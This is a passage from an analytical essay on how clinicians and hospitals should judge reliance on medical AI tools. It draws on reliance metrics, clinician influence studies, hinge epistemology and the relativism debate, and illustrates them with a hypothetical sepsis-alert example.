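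Lind and Moss also followed the AI in half of their disagreements with it, so neither over-relied or under-relied in Guo and colleagues' sense. But Moss followed it on the wrong scans. Guo and colleagues call the accuracy lost this way *discrimination loss*, and the accuracy lost by following the AI too often or too rarely *reliance loss*. They measure both as a share of the largest possible gain from combining the human and the AI. The doctors and the AI each got 75 right alone, and the ideal is 93, so the possible gain was 18 right answers. Lind missed 2 of those 18, or 11%, and Moss missed all of them.

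Even the ideal decision-maker gets two of the disagreements wrong: the sharp scan that the AI misread and the blurred one that the doctors misread. Both of Schemmer and colleagues' rates would therefore be 95%, although nobody could have done better with the same information.

Separating the two kinds of loss can change how we interpret an experiment. In an earlier study using law school admission test questions, the researchers suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that people followed the AI somewhat too often, but that this caused little loss. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. A hospital with the same problem would gain little by telling staff to be more skeptical in general, and would need to help them recognize the cases where the tool tends to fail.

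This definition is hard to apply because somebody has to work out what was knowable. Guo and colleagues can only estimate upper and lower limits for the ideal score when each case contains a lot of information, as medical cases usually do. Schemmer and colleagues' rates require only the clinician's answers before and after seeing the advice, the advice itself and the correct answer. This makes them a practical way to check whether a group of clinicians has a problem with reliance, though they are poorly suited to judging whether one doctor acted reasonably in one case.

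### Four medical studies of influence

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) applied a larger set of measures to four studies in which clinicians answered before and after seeing AI advice. They report a total of 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although the participant counts they list for the four studies add up to 314.

| | Endoscopy | Spine X-ray | ECG | Knee MRI |
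|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Accuracy of the AI | 80% | 78% | 70% | 80% |
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Answers changed after the advice | 8% | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Self-anchoring | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 |

The *influence index* measures how much clinicians' agreement with the AI increased from their first to their final answers, corrected for chance agreement. *Self-anchoring* is how often clinicians kept a wrong answer despite correct advice, divided by how often they switched to the correct one. A value well above 1 means they mostly ignored good advice.

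Clinicians in the X-ray and MRI studies agreed with the AI at almost the same rate, but the orthopedists reading X-rays changed their answers four times as often as the radiologists reading MRI scans. Most of the radiologists' agreement came from cases in which they and the AI had independently given the same answer. When the radiologists were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their answer far more often than they changed it.

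Campagner and colleagues also measured automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking. In all four studies, clinicians who had a correct answer and then received wrong advice kept their answer more often than they gave it up. Trials that deliberately give doctors wrong advice test automation bias more directly.

These figures are not a good basis for ranking medical specialties. The X-ray study had seven participants and 12 images, and in the other three studies the researchers simulated the AI. The clinicians filled in online questionnaires about old cases. Campagner and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for the chance that some would look significant by luck, and they present the studies mainly as a demonstration of their method. The MRI study's influence index of zero is hard to reconcile with the results for its subgroups, which are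 all positive. The exact values do not affect the broader finding that similar agreement can occur with very different amounts of influence.

### Whether reliance is the right thing to measure

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers focus too much on measuring trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. These measures suit cases where a clinician accepts or rejects a diagnosis, but a lot of clinical work is different. A doctor may follow only part of a treatment recommendation. An alert that does well in an experiment may be useless on the ward because it appears after the doctor has entered the order. Clinicians also use AI in unplanned ways, such as showing its explanation to a patient or using it to justify a decision to a colleague.

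The usual measures of reliance are hard to apply when wrong advice does some good. An incorrect diagnosis might prompt a doctor to run a test or schedule an early follow-up that helps the patient. A nurse who checks on a patient because of a false sepsis alert might discover a different problem, but a study that scored only the sepsis prediction would count the visit as over-reliance. With AI-drafted notes, there is often no first answer to compare with the final one, so the two-answer method cannot be used.

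These are good reasons not to judge a tool by reliance alone, but reliance still matters. A tool might help doctors explain their decisions to patients while also leading them to miss fractures, and a hospital would need to know about both. Sivaraman and colleagues want researchers to keep measures of reliance but run more realistic experiments, for example ones in which radiologists write their diagnosis in free text, as they would for a real patient, rather than accepting or rejecting the AI's.

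Guo and colleagues' approach can in principle accommodate much of the objection, because it doesn't require the action to be a diagnosis or the payoff to be diagnostic accuracy. For a sepsis alert, the action could be going to the bedside, and the payoff could be the patient's health minus the value of the nurse's time. That payoff would be much harder to measure than diagnostic accuracy. Sivaraman and colleagues support their argument with examples but don't estimate how much benefit the usual studies miss, so it is unclear how often measuring it would change the conclusion about a tool.

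### From the clinician to the hospital

Hospitals set the rules clinicians work within, such as where a tool runs, what score triggers an alert and who has to respond. Staff can follow these rules sensibly and still fail patients because the rules are bad. For example, if Michigan had copied Emory's alert threshold, measuring how its nurses responded to alerts would not have revealed the warnings they never received.

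Schemmer and colleagues' rates require a first answer and then a second one, which a hospital deciding whether to adopt a tool does not give, so the decision-theoretic definition is easier to extend to hospitals. A hospital's policy for using a tool is appropriate reliance if the hospital could expect the policy to serve patients at least as well as the practical alternatives, including not using the tool, based on evidence it had or could reasonably have obtained.

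Guo and colleagues' baseline suggests that clinicians with the tool should do at least as well as the better of the clinicians alone and the tool alone. A policy can exceed this minimum if it takes account of where the tool works. For example, Mass General Brigham's sepsis model ranked patients much better in the emergency department than in intensive care. A hospital with similar results might reasonably turn the alerts on in the emergency department and leave them off in intensive care.

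Hindsight can mislead people about hospitals too. Hospital A may have been reasonable to switch on its sepsis tool even if the tool fails after three months, and Hospital B may have been reasonable to wait even if its silent trial goes well. But a hospital has more opportunity than a doctor at the bedside to gather evidence before it decides, and it can keep gathering evidence afterwards. Campagner and colleagues recommend periodically adjusting AI systems, and the way people work with them, in response to evidence about how people use them. If A ignored repeated reports of missed cases, its policy would become over-reliant, however reasonable it was at the start. B would be under-relying if it kept the tool off after a sound local test had succeeded.

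Both hospitals could accept this definition and still make different choices about the same tool, because their default presumptions lead them to expect different things from it.

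## What a hospital takes for granted about an AI tool

Hospitals A and B have the same evidence about the same sepsis tool, and each fills the gaps in that evidence with an assumption. "This tool is reliable" can express at least three kinds of assumption, and staff respond differently under each when something goes wrong. Suppose the tool gives low scores in one week to three patients who then develop sepsis.

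A hospital may treat the tool's reliability as a *hypothesis*, a claim that staff are testing, as Hospital B does during its silent trial. Staff record the tool's hits and misses, and the three missed cases count against that claim.

It may instead be a *default presumption*, as it is at Hospital A. The missed cases still matter, but somebody has to notice them and argue that they justify switching the tool off.

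Or it may be a *hinge*, a commitment that the hospital holds fixed while it tests other things. When the tool misses a case, staff then look for the mistake somewhere else, such as a late blood count from the laboratory or a wrong diagnosis recorded by a doctor, and never count the miss against the tool.

### Hinges

The term comes from *On Certainty*, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's notes from 1949 to 1951. He was interested in claims that people almost never doubt, such as "the earth has existed for a very long time". A geologist who dates a layer of rock takes this for granted. If the geologist seriously doubted it, the rock would no longer be evidence about the distant past.

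Wittgenstein compares claims that people take for granted to the hinges of a door: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." Testing one claim always involves holding others fixed, no matter how much time people have to investigate.

In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) illustrates how people treat evidence that seems to conflict with a hinge. Someone who buys two apples and three pears, and then finds only four pieces of fruit, assumes that they dropped one or miscounted, not that two plus three is four.

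Coliva distinguishes two kinds of hinge. All empirical inquiry presupposes *de jure* hinges, such as "there are physical objects". *De facto* hinges, such as one's own name, stay fixed only in some inquiries or contexts, usually because long experience has made people certain of them. People can give them up. One of Wittgenstein's examples was the claim that nobody had ever been on the Moon, which stopped being true about two decades later. Galileo inherited the belief that the Earth was at the center of the universe, came to treat it as a hypothesis, and finally abandoned it. Some philosophers call only the *de jure* kind "hinges" and regard the rest as well-entrenched beliefs.

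An assumption about an AI tool could only be a *de facto* hinge, since medicine managed without such tools until recently. Coliva's paper does not discuss how hospitals test software, but B's silent trial shows how the idea applies. To evaluate the tool, B's analysts compare its output with laboratory results, times in the patient record and a definition of sepsis. If they doubted all of these at once, they could not learn anything about the tool from a mismatch between its score and the outcome. They could audit the recorded times later, but they would have to take something else for granted to do so. Hospital A needs most of the same background to make sense of its staff's reports, and this overlap will matter for whether the two hospitals' disagreement leads to relativism.

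### Trust before evidence

Coliva describes trust as an unquestioning stance, in which people rely on something without asking whether they should. On this account, trust has to come before any judgment of reliability, just as children have to believe adults before they can learn how to doubt them. People can call a source reliable only after they have checked it, and they can check it only if they already trust something, such as their senses, their memory and whoever taught them to check.

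This kind of trust does not require goodwill from the thing trusted, so it can extend to objects, as when climbers trust their ropes. But people can use something without trusting it. For Coliva, a person who drives a faulty car because they have no other way to get to work is only taking a risk.

Coliva also argues that trust is the normal starting point and that distrust needs a reason, such as repeated or serious failures. The argument shows that a hospital must trust something before it can test anything, but not that it must start by trusting a new sepsis tool. Hospital B already trusts its laboratory and its records, so the argument doesn't favor Hospital A.

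Coliva allows exceptions that suit B better. A parent with no evidence against a babysitter may still check references before hiring, out of prudence, because so much is at stake. A neutral start can also be reasonable when experts disagree, as Epic and most outside researchers did over version 1 of Epic's sepsis model.

High stakes do not always favor neutrality, though. Coliva points out that courts presume a defendant innocent because a wrongful conviction would be so serious. Hospital A could similarly argue that it presumes the tool reliable because patients may die if it delays. A hospital cannot choose between the two presumptions using a theory of trust alone. It has to compare the harm from using a bad tool with the harm from withholding a good one.

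*Hinges and AI* (Coliva, 2026) extends the account to artificial intelligence. It argues that hinge trust, which carries no moral connotations, explains people's trust in AI, when they have it, better than existing accounts do. It also distinguishes trust from trustworthiness and holds that current debates about AI are really about trustworthiness. A hospital could measure the two separately. It could observe whether nurses question alerts to learn something about their trust, and run a silent trial to help show whether the tool is trustworthy.

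### Pritchard's objection

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard, whom Coliva names as a dissenter, argues that hinge commitments are neither presuppositions nor a form of trust. People can withhold trust, and they can trust while still having doubts, as when someone trusts a new accountant but wonders whether the accountant is any good. By contrast, nobody chooses a hinge commitment such as the certainty of having hands, and learning that it has no rational basis does not weaken it. Presuppositions also differ from hinge commitments, because a scientist can adopt a presupposition without believing it and drop it when it stops being useful.

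Pritchard draws on two examples from Wittgenstein's notes. If water froze over a flame, Wittgenstein would be astonished but might leave physicists to explain it. If a man he had known for years turned out to be someone else, his doubt would spread to everything. For Pritchard, only the certainty about the man's identity is a hinge. The belief about water is ordinary knowledge, well supported by evidence, and it makes sense to speak of trusting a textbook on such matters.

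Coliva replies that Pritchard uses other philosophers' notions of trust, which arguably do not fit Wittgenstein's. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how strictly to define "trust" and "hinge".

No AI tool is a hinge by Pritchard's standard. A committee can vote to switch off a sepsis score, and if the score turned out to be worthless, staff would be dismayed but would not start to doubt basic beliefs such as their own names. A tool could become a hinge within a particular hospital by Coliva's looser standard, which is more useful here because the practical danger is that people stop testing the tool, whatever they feel about it. The concept applies imperfectly to hospitals, because Wittgenstein and Pritchard describe the certainty of individual people, and a hospital has no feelings of certainty. An observer has to infer what a hospital takes for granted from what its staff never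 check.

### Whether anyone can trust an AI tool

A separate dispute is whether "trust" is the right word for people's attitude to AI. Hatherley (2020) argues in *Limits of trust in medical AI* that doctors and patients can rely on AI but cannot trust it. The argument begins with two cases. A burglar relies on a homeowner to leave at 9 a.m. on Monday, as she has for the past month. A man with a painful chronic illness trusts the doctor who has treated him for 15 years. Both count on someone, but it would be odd to say that the burglar trusts the homeowner the way the patient trusts the doctor.

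Hatherley considers two accounts of trust. One is that trusting a doctor involves a belief about the doctor's motives, such as goodwill. The other is that it involves thinking the doctor *ought* to help, which places an obligation on the doctor. AI has no motives and cannot bear obligations, so neither account applies to it. If a tool's wrong diagnosis led to a death, people would blame its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. Hatherley would therefore replace the phrase "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

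Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, defends a kind of trust that does not require the tool to have goodwill. A clinician trusts a tool by giving it *discretionary authority*, which means letting it answer a question they would otherwise have judged themselves, because they expect it to answer well and that is its purpose. For example, a doctor who once decided whether to treat a frail patient from a few test results and her own observations may now decide largely from a color-coded risk score. Nickel argues that this transfer creates an obligation to the doctor. Since the tool cannot bear this obligation, it falls on the people who designed and deployed the tool and invited the doctor to trust it. The doctor can trust these people even though she has probably never met them, just as people trust whoever delivers their packages.

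Hatherley's argument is an objection to the idea that a tool can owe anyone anything. It doesn't count against Nickel's account, because Nickel agrees that a tool can't and, like Hatherley, holds people responsible. Coliva's account avoids the argument for a different reason, because Coliva denies that trust requires goodwill or the possibility of betrayal. For example, a mother may trust her daughter to put the pasta water on and not feel betrayed when the daughter forgets.

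The remaining dispute is partly about which word has better effects. *Before and beyond trust* (Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues, 2021) raises the concern that asking the public to trust medical AI draws attention away from the enforceable rules that would make it safe to rely on. The word "trust" is also ambiguous. *Between map and maze* (Piehl, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 82 publications on trust in healthcare AI and sorted their conceptions of trust into five overlapping groups. In the largest group, with 30 publications, trust depends on whether a system meets principles such as transparency and validation. Other groups treat trust as the user's attitude or as something that develops between people and institutions. A hospital's report of high trust in a tool is therefore hard to interpret unless the hospital explains what it measured.

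Ferrario and colleagues proposed that a doctor trusts a tool when, after enough experience with it, the doctor stops monitoring its performance. Unlike Coliva's trust, this kind comes after evidence. Nickel considers the definition too thin because it leaves out what the tool's makers owe the doctor. It may still be the most practical definition, because a hospital can look for whether anyone else keeps checking the tool once clinicians have stopped.

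### An analyzer, a sepsis score and a drafted treatment plan

The philosophers' arguments do not show which kind of assumption a hospital is making about a given tool. The three examples here apply their ideas and are not findings from any study.

When a laboratory analyzer reports a patient's potassium level, a doctor on the ward normally acts on the number without asking whether the machine works. If the result is surprising, the doctor first suspects a kidney problem or a damaged blood sample. The analyzer's reliability is a hinge in the looser sense for the doctor, but for laboratory staff it is closer to a hypothesis, which they routinely test by running control samples with known values. If the controls came out wrong, the staff would stop reporting results until they found the fault. The doctor can reasonably rely on the machine without checking it because the laboratory staff check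 it and have the authority to stop its use.

A sepsis score can become just as familiar on the ward without similar checks. Hospital A depends on staff to report failures. Staff can easily notice false alarms, but a missed case produces no alert, and nobody may think to look up the patient's score. In the earlier made-up example of 1,000 patients, the tool caught 40 of 50 cases and raised 95 false alarms. If it caught only 25 cases with the same number of false alarms, it would miss half of all cases instead of a fifth. The share of alerts that were right would fall from about 30% to 21%, but the main change on the ward would be slightly fewer alerts, 120 instead of 135.

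To find this out, someone at A has to start with the patients who had sepsis and check how many the tool flagged in time. A could also decide in advance what result would make it switch the tool off. If A does neither, its presumption works like a hinge, even if the tool is under review according to its written policy. Hospital B faces the same risk after a successful trial, because its patients, its records or the tool may change. The 2024 national survey showed that many hospitals cannot say they check most of their models after launch.

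A case that the tool missed while the record system was down is weak evidence against it compared with one that it missed on an ordinary day. Coliva similarly observes that people have good reason to distrust their eyesight if it fails in good light, but not if it fails in a dark room. But if a hospital finds something abnormal about every failure, no failure could disprove the tool's reliability.

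Language models that draft treatment advice are harder to classify. Nickel suggests asking which question a clinician is letting a tool answer, whether there are good reasons for letting it do so, whether the clinician has access to those reasons, and whether the tool's authority has proper limits. Clinicians use a readmission score to answer one question, but they may ask a language model a different one for every patient, so good results on common infections would not justify relying on it for a rare drug interaction. Nickel also notes that a tool that makes factual statements presents them as true, much as a person does, and so creates similar expectations. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus compares chatbots with more familiar sources of information and argues that they pose a new problem for readers deciding what to believe.

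A hospital that has a doctor review each AI draft is assuming that doctors will catch the errors, even if it assumes nothing about the drafts themselves. But the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study sometimes gave up correct answers when the AI was wrong.

A hospital could test the assumption by having independent clinicians review a sample of signed plans, or by planting errors in drafts for simulated patients and counting how many the doctors correct. It would learn more from either than from counting how often doctors edit the drafts, since agreement alone is a poor measure of reliance. If it does neither, it may discover that the assumption was wrong only after a patient has been harmed.

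## Whether divergent assumptions lead to relativism

The claim that reliability is "all relative" could mean that hospitals start from different assumptions, which is true, or that each hospital may be reasonable given what it knows. It is epistemic relativism only if it means that there is no neutral ground for ranking the assumptions of Hospitals A and B.

Reasonable disagreement between hospitals does not imply relativism, because new evidence may show both sides which was right. A hospital can also act on its own assumption without being relativist. If Hospital A's committee thinks its assumption is correct, it must also think Hospital B is too cautious, whereas a relativist would say that neither hospital's assumption is better.

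### The argument for relativism

In *Can Hinge Epistemology Close the Door on Epistemic Relativism?*, Piedrahita (2021) builds the argument from four theses about *epistemic systems*, the sets of basic methods and assumptions that people use to decide what to believe.

- *Dependence*: beliefs are justified only relative to a particular epistemic system.
- *Pluralism*: there are radically different epistemic systems.
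- *Incommensurability*: when two radically different systems compete, no rational method independent of both could justify one over the other.
- *Equal validity*: all epistemic systems are equally valid.

Piedrahita treats each thesis as necessary for this kind of relativism and the four together as sufficient, so refuting any one of them would block the argument.

Philosophers often illustrate relativism with the dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine in the early 1600s. Galileo relied on observation and held that the Earth moves around the Sun. Bellarmine treated the Bible as evidence about the heavens and held that the Earth stays still at the center of the universe. Each man was justified by his own standards. If Galileo had defended observation by citing observations, or Bellarmine had defended the Bible by quoting it, the argument would have been circular, and the other man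 could reasonably have rejected it.

This kind of relativism concerns justification, and Piedrahita points out that it does not imply that all systems are equally reliable. A relativist could accept that B's approach catches more bad tools than A's and still deny that B is better justified. That limits how much relativism would matter to a hospital, which mainly wants to know which approach catches more. But relativism would matter again if A and B could not agree on how to count bad tools.

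Hinges, the commitments that people hold fixed while they test other things, seem to make relativism more likely. If all justification depends on hinges that nobody can justify, people with different hinges may have no way to settle a dispute. *Epistemic Pluralism, Epistemic Relativism and ‘Hinge’ Epistemology* (Carter, 2017) reports that many commentators have read Wittgenstein as a relativist for this reason. *Relativism and hinge epistemology* (Coliva, 2019) surveys the main theories of hinges and concludes that most contemporary ones are not committed to relativism.

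### What each hospital's conclusion depends on

The same vendor file seems to justify switching the tool on at A but not at B, because each committee fills the gaps in the file with a different assumption. This is a good, though limited, case for dependence.

Divergent assumptions alone do not lead to relativism, since everyone's conclusions depend on other things they believe. Relativism requires assumptions that nobody could test or justify, known as hinges. Coliva and Palmira's *Disagreement Unhinged, Constitutivism-Style* offers a way to identify them, which is to ask whether evidence or reasoning could settle a disagreement about a deeply held claim. If it could, the claim is an entrenched belief and not a hinge. "Nobody will ever land on the Sun" is an entrenched belief, because observation could settle it. "There is an external world" is a hinge, because any evidence for it already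 takes physical objects for granted. A claim does not become a hinge just because people currently lack the evidence or the means to collect it.

By this test, "the sepsis tool works on our patients" is not a hinge at either hospital, because a silent trial could settle it. This holds even if nobody at A ever checks the tool. Under a looser standard, the tool becomes a hinge once staff stop checking it.

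A's broader presumption, that vendors' results usually carry over, is a harder case because it is a rule for handling evidence, and so looks more like part of an epistemic system. But hospitals can test it too. If a group of hospitals looked back at 20 tools they had tested locally and found that 18 did about as well as the vendor had reported, B would have a reason to relax its testing. If only 8 had done so, A would have a reason to start testing before launch. These results would not settle how much delay to accept to avoid a bad tool, which is partly a question of values, but they would give the hospitals evidence on the factual part of their disagreement.

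### Whether the hospitals have different systems

Carter distinguishes weaker and stronger forms of pluralism. That epistemic systems are not all identical is trivially true, and plenty of evidence shows that some differ a great deal. One of Carter's examples is the Yaohnanen people of Vanuatu, who regarded Britain's Prince Philip as the son of a mountain spirit because he seemed to fit their legends. Relativists need the even stronger claim that some systems have too little in common for either side to persuade the other rationally.

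Coliva (2010), in *Was Wittgenstein an epistemic relativist?*, doubts that even Galileo and Bellarmine had separate epistemic systems. Bellarmine had to use his eyes to read the Bible and ordinary reasoning to interpret it. On this view, relying on Scripture was a primitive kind of science within the one system that everybody shares.

Piedrahita thinks the relativist can reply that Bellarmine needed his eyes to read the Bible, but his eyesight did not justify his belief in what it said. Two people can therefore use the same method even though only one treats it as a source of reasons for the disputed belief.

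This answer has some force for Bellarmine but little for the hospitals. A and B both count the patients who develop sepsis, follow them up and trust their laboratories' blood counts. Both also treat the results as reasons to keep or reject the tool. A intends to withdraw the tool if local evidence counts against it, so its justification for using the tool depends partly on what happens to its patients. A hospital would resemble Bellarmine more closely if it took a vendor's certificate as proof that a tool worked, no matter what happened to the patients.

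Coliva also argues, in *Hinges, radical skepticism, relativism and alethic pluralism*, a reply to the philosopher Natalie Ashton, that an alternative system supports an interesting kind of relativism only if its verdicts conflict with ours and creatures like us could really adopt it. It is hard to imagine a working hospital that did not treat deaths and missed diagnoses as evidence about a diagnostic tool. A and B differ in when they look at this evidence and what they do in the meantime, but these differences do not make their systems radically different.

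### Whether evidence can settle the dispute

Shared methods do not guarantee that A and B can agree. Carter argues that common ground must be neutral, so that both sides can accept it, and discriminating, so that it favors one side. A scientist and a Yaohnanen leader could both accept the rule that one may infer a claim from itself, but it would not help them decide whether Prince Philip was divine. A rule that only scientific evidence counts would settle the question, but the Yaohnanen leader would have no reason to accept it. A local test of a sepsis tool can be both neutral and discriminating, because the two committees can agree on its design before they know the result, and the result can go against either of them.

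In *Wittgensteinian Hinge Epistemology and Deep Disagreement*, Pritchard (2021) argues that people can rationally resolve even disputes over hinges, though only indirectly. On this account, all of a person's particular hinges express one general commitment, that they are not radically mistaken in their beliefs. The particular claims that express it depend on what else the person believes. For example, someone who wakes up in the hospital after a serious car accident may sensibly check whether they still have both hands. Their general commitment has not changed, but their beliefs about the accident now give them reason to question the claim that they have two hands.

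Pritchard therefore advises using shared beliefs to change a person's other beliefs, rather than attacking their hinges directly. The hinges may then change too. This is slow, and some people may never change their minds, but Pritchard regards that as a practical difficulty. Relativism would require that there be no rational way to resolve the disagreement, even in principle.

In *Against Pritchard's refutation of epistemic relativism*, Gariazzo (2025) accepts that the indirect route works in some disputes but denies that it works in all. People must share many beliefs about everyday events to understand each other, but those beliefs may not settle their dispute. In Gariazzo's reconstruction, Galileo and Bellarmine could have resolved their dispute because it met four conditions. The last column of the table below applies these conditions to the hospitals.

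| Condition | Galileo and Bellarmine | Hospitals A and B |
|---|---|---|
| One side holds the disputed commitment | Bellarmine treats the Bible as evidence about the heavens | A treats the vendor's results as evidence about its own patients |
| That side also accepts a principle that it puts first if the two conflict | Prefer explanations with greater predictive power | Withdraw a tool if local evidence counts against it |
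| Both sides recognize the same facts | What astronomers observe | Which patients had sepsis, and what the tool's scores were |
| Those facts favor one side | They favor Galileo, given later astronomy | A good local test could favor either side |

Gariazzo also presents Pritchard with a dilemma. If being rational includes assessing evidence much as scientists do, then rational people may well be able to resolve their disputes, but only because this definition already rules out relativism. If being rational means only being coherent and open-minded, there is no guarantee that rational people can resolve their disputes.

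This seems a fair objection to Pritchard's general argument, but it does not make the hospitals' dispute unresolvable. Gariazzo says real disputes that meet all four conditions may be extremely hard to find. The dispute between A and B comes close to meeting them because each hospital has said in advance what would change its mind.

In practice, though, A might explain away every case that the tool misses. Piedrahita argues that people in such situations should give up a hinge if keeping it could lead them to think that they are radically deceived, provided that they could accept an alternative that would not. Once Bellarmine had seen Galileo's evidence, he could keep relying on Scripture for astronomy only by rejecting a good deal of geometry and optics. Similarly, A could treat the tool as infallible only by concluding that its own laboratory, recorded times and doctors' diagnoses were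 wrong whenever they conflicted with the score, even though A relies on those sources for nearly everything else it does.

Piedrahita's reply works best in extreme cases. If a tool catches 65% of sepsis cases instead of 80%, no one faces radical deception, and A could explain the shortfall without giving up much else. Ordinary statistics, such as the number of cases needed to rule out bad luck, would be more useful there.

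### When experts disagree about the right answer

The condition that both sides recognize the same facts is probably the hardest for hospitals to meet. For many AI tools, the only available reference standard is expert opinion. If the experts disagree, A and B may each find experts who support their own views.

In the NYU Langone Health and University of Texas at Austin comparison, where general-purpose models beat specialized ones, three clinicians scored each answer to the 100 real queries on a four-point scale. They agreed little, as Lee (2026), an emergency physician, points out in the essay *Medicine Doesn't Have a Ground Truth*. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.10 and 0.20. Agreement became respectable only when the researchers reduced the scores to acceptable or unacceptable.

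A second comparison got the opposite result. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), practicing US clinicians judged answers in their own specialties without knowing which tool had produced them. They rated OpenEvidence more accurate, useful and complete than three general-purpose models.

OpenEvidence has also asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the first study, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest and serious flaws in its methods, according to the digital health journal JMIR. The study's peer reviewers had raised a different concern, that the AI models used to judge some of the answers may favor general-purpose models like themselves, because such models train on the answers to the benchmark questions.

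More ordinary explanations for the expert panels' different verdicts should be ruled out before concluding, as a relativist might, that each panel was right by its own standards. The second comparison tested newer models. According to that paper, clinicians may use the two kinds of tools for different purposes and in different ways, and prompts written for each general-purpose model might have improved the results. The dispute also depends on shared standards, since complaints about conflicts of interest and biased judges have force only if both sides agree that a fair test should avoid them.

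*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) provides more direct evidence about why experts disagree. HealthBench is an OpenAI benchmark for which physicians judged whether AI answers to health questions met specific criteria. If the physicians had disagreed because each had a different general standard, some should have been consistently stricter than others. But physician identity and medical specialty each explained only a small share of the variation in disagreement. About 82% of the variation was at the level of individual cases. Physicians disagreed most about answers of middling quality. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a case had gaps that more information could have filled, but they were no higher when medicine had no clear answer.

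This suggests that giving experts fuller information could reduce their disagreement, which counts against relativism. But the evidence is fairly weak, because this kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation. Most of the disagreement seems to reflect idiosyncratic reactions to particular cases, and a relativist could argue that deeper differences in standards explain those reactions.

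If experts remain divided after seeing everything relevant, A and B can at least agree on how the experts are divided. For example, both could accept that six out of ten specialists approved an answer, although they wanted to know more than that. Later events sometimes settle the matter, as when a biopsy shows which radiologist read a scan correctly. There may be no such event for advice about a rare combination of diseases that nobody has studied.

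### When each hospital chooses its own definition

Hospital A might score its sepsis tool using SEP-1, the definition for quality reporting, while Hospital B uses Sepsis-3, the research definition. Since the choice affects how well the tool appears to perform, each hospital could pick whichever definition supported the decision it had already made.

A and B can deal with much of this problem by applying both definitions to both sets of records. B can accept A's count of SEP-1 cases without thinking that SEP-1 is a good definition. They may still disagree about which definition to use, and the relativist has a better argument here, because no count of Sepsis-3 cases could show that Sepsis-3 is the right definition.

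However, evidence can show how well a definition serves its purpose. If an alert is meant to find patients in danger, the hospitals can check which definition of sepsis better identifies those who later die or need intensive care. They can count deaths without relying on either definition.

The hospitals may also have different purposes. Hospital A may want to predict its results on quality reports, while Hospital B wants to find patients who need antibiotics. They are then asking different questions, and both may have the right answer, just as a tool can work in one department and fail in another. If they disagree about which purpose should come first, they disagree about values, not about what the evidence shows.

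### When a tool affects its own test results

Once staff act on a tool's output, they may change the outcomes they later use to evaluate it. The made-up sepsis tool described earlier flags 135 of 1,000 patients. Of those 135, 40 would develop sepsis if nobody acted on the alerts. If staff do act, and early treatment prevents sepsis in 16 of the 40, the records will show only 24 correct alerts.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose early treatment prevents no cases, but the alerts lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 19 patients whose organs are failing for some other reason. Those 19 patients now count as sepsis cases under a definition that depends on those orders.

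| | Alerts recorded as correct | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | 40 of 135 | 30% | 80% (40 of 50) |
| Alerts on, 16 cases prevented | 24 of 135 | 18% | 71% (24 of 34) |
| Alerts on, 19 patients wrongly counted as cases | 59 of 135 | 44% | 86% (59 of 69) |

Each patient's score is the same in all three rows, but the tool looks worst when it prevents sepsis and best when it leads to unnecessary treatment.

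Some tools could make their own predictions come true. If doctors withdraw treatment because a score indicates that a patient has almost no chance of surviving, the patient's death will count as a correct prediction.

Hospitals come closest here to the circularity in the relativist's argument. Bellarmine could defend the Bible only by quoting it, and A would similarly be judging the tool by outcomes it had helped produce. B's silent trial avoids this problem because clinicians cannot act on scores they do not see. A could also avoid it, for example by turning on the alerts in randomly chosen wards and comparing deaths there with deaths in the other wards. The silent trial tests whether the scores are right, while the ward comparison tests whether the alerts help, but A and B could both accept the result of either method.

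Sometimes it may be too late for any such test. If every hospital has used a tool for years, doctors may have forgotten how to work without it, and older records may no longer be comparable. A and B might then never learn how their patients would have done without the tool. But both would lack the same evidence, and as Coliva and Palmira point out, a lack of evidence does not by itself turn a claim into a hinge. Both hospitals would have a reason to be less confident, but no reason to think that their answers are right by their own standards.

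### Two reasonable responses to the same evidence

A and B might have the same evidence, disagree, and both be reasonable. *Permissivism* is the view that the same evidence can support more than one rational attitude toward a claim. Its opponents hold that a body of evidence always supports exactly one.

Galileo's dispute with Bellarmine may be an example. Piedrahita notes that no observation at the time proved that the Earth moves. The astronomer Tycho Brahe had a rival model that kept the Earth at the center and fitted the observations equally well. Bellarmine wrote in 1615 that if someone truly demonstrated that the Earth circles the Sun, people would have to take great care in explaining the passages of Scripture that seemed to contradict this. Perhaps both men were reasonable then, although nobody with today's evidence could reasonably agree with Bellarmine.

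A simple calculation shows how evidence can bring two reasonable starting points together. Suppose that the sepsis tool catches either 80% of a hospital's cases or only 50%, and that there are no other possibilities. Before any local test, A is 90% confident that the figure is 80%, while B is 50% confident. They then look at 20 local sepsis cases, of which the tool caught 11. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, tells each hospital how to revise its odds:

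odds after the test = odds before × (probability of the result if the tool catches 80% ÷ probability if it catches 50%)

The fraction in brackets is about 0.046, because a result of 11 out of 20 is much more likely if the tool catches only half of all cases. A's odds fall from 9 to about 0.42, a probability of 29%.

| | A's confidence that the tool catches 80% | B's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 90% | 50% |
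| After 20 cases, 11 caught | 29% | 4% |
| After 40 cases, 22 caught | 2% | 0.2% |

After 40 cases, the two hospitals' initial confidence in the tool hardly matters. But if A had treated the tool's reliability as a hinge, which in this model means starting with 100% confidence in it, no result could have changed that confidence. The hospitals would also fail to converge if they disagreed about which patients had sepsis, because they would not be updating on the same results.

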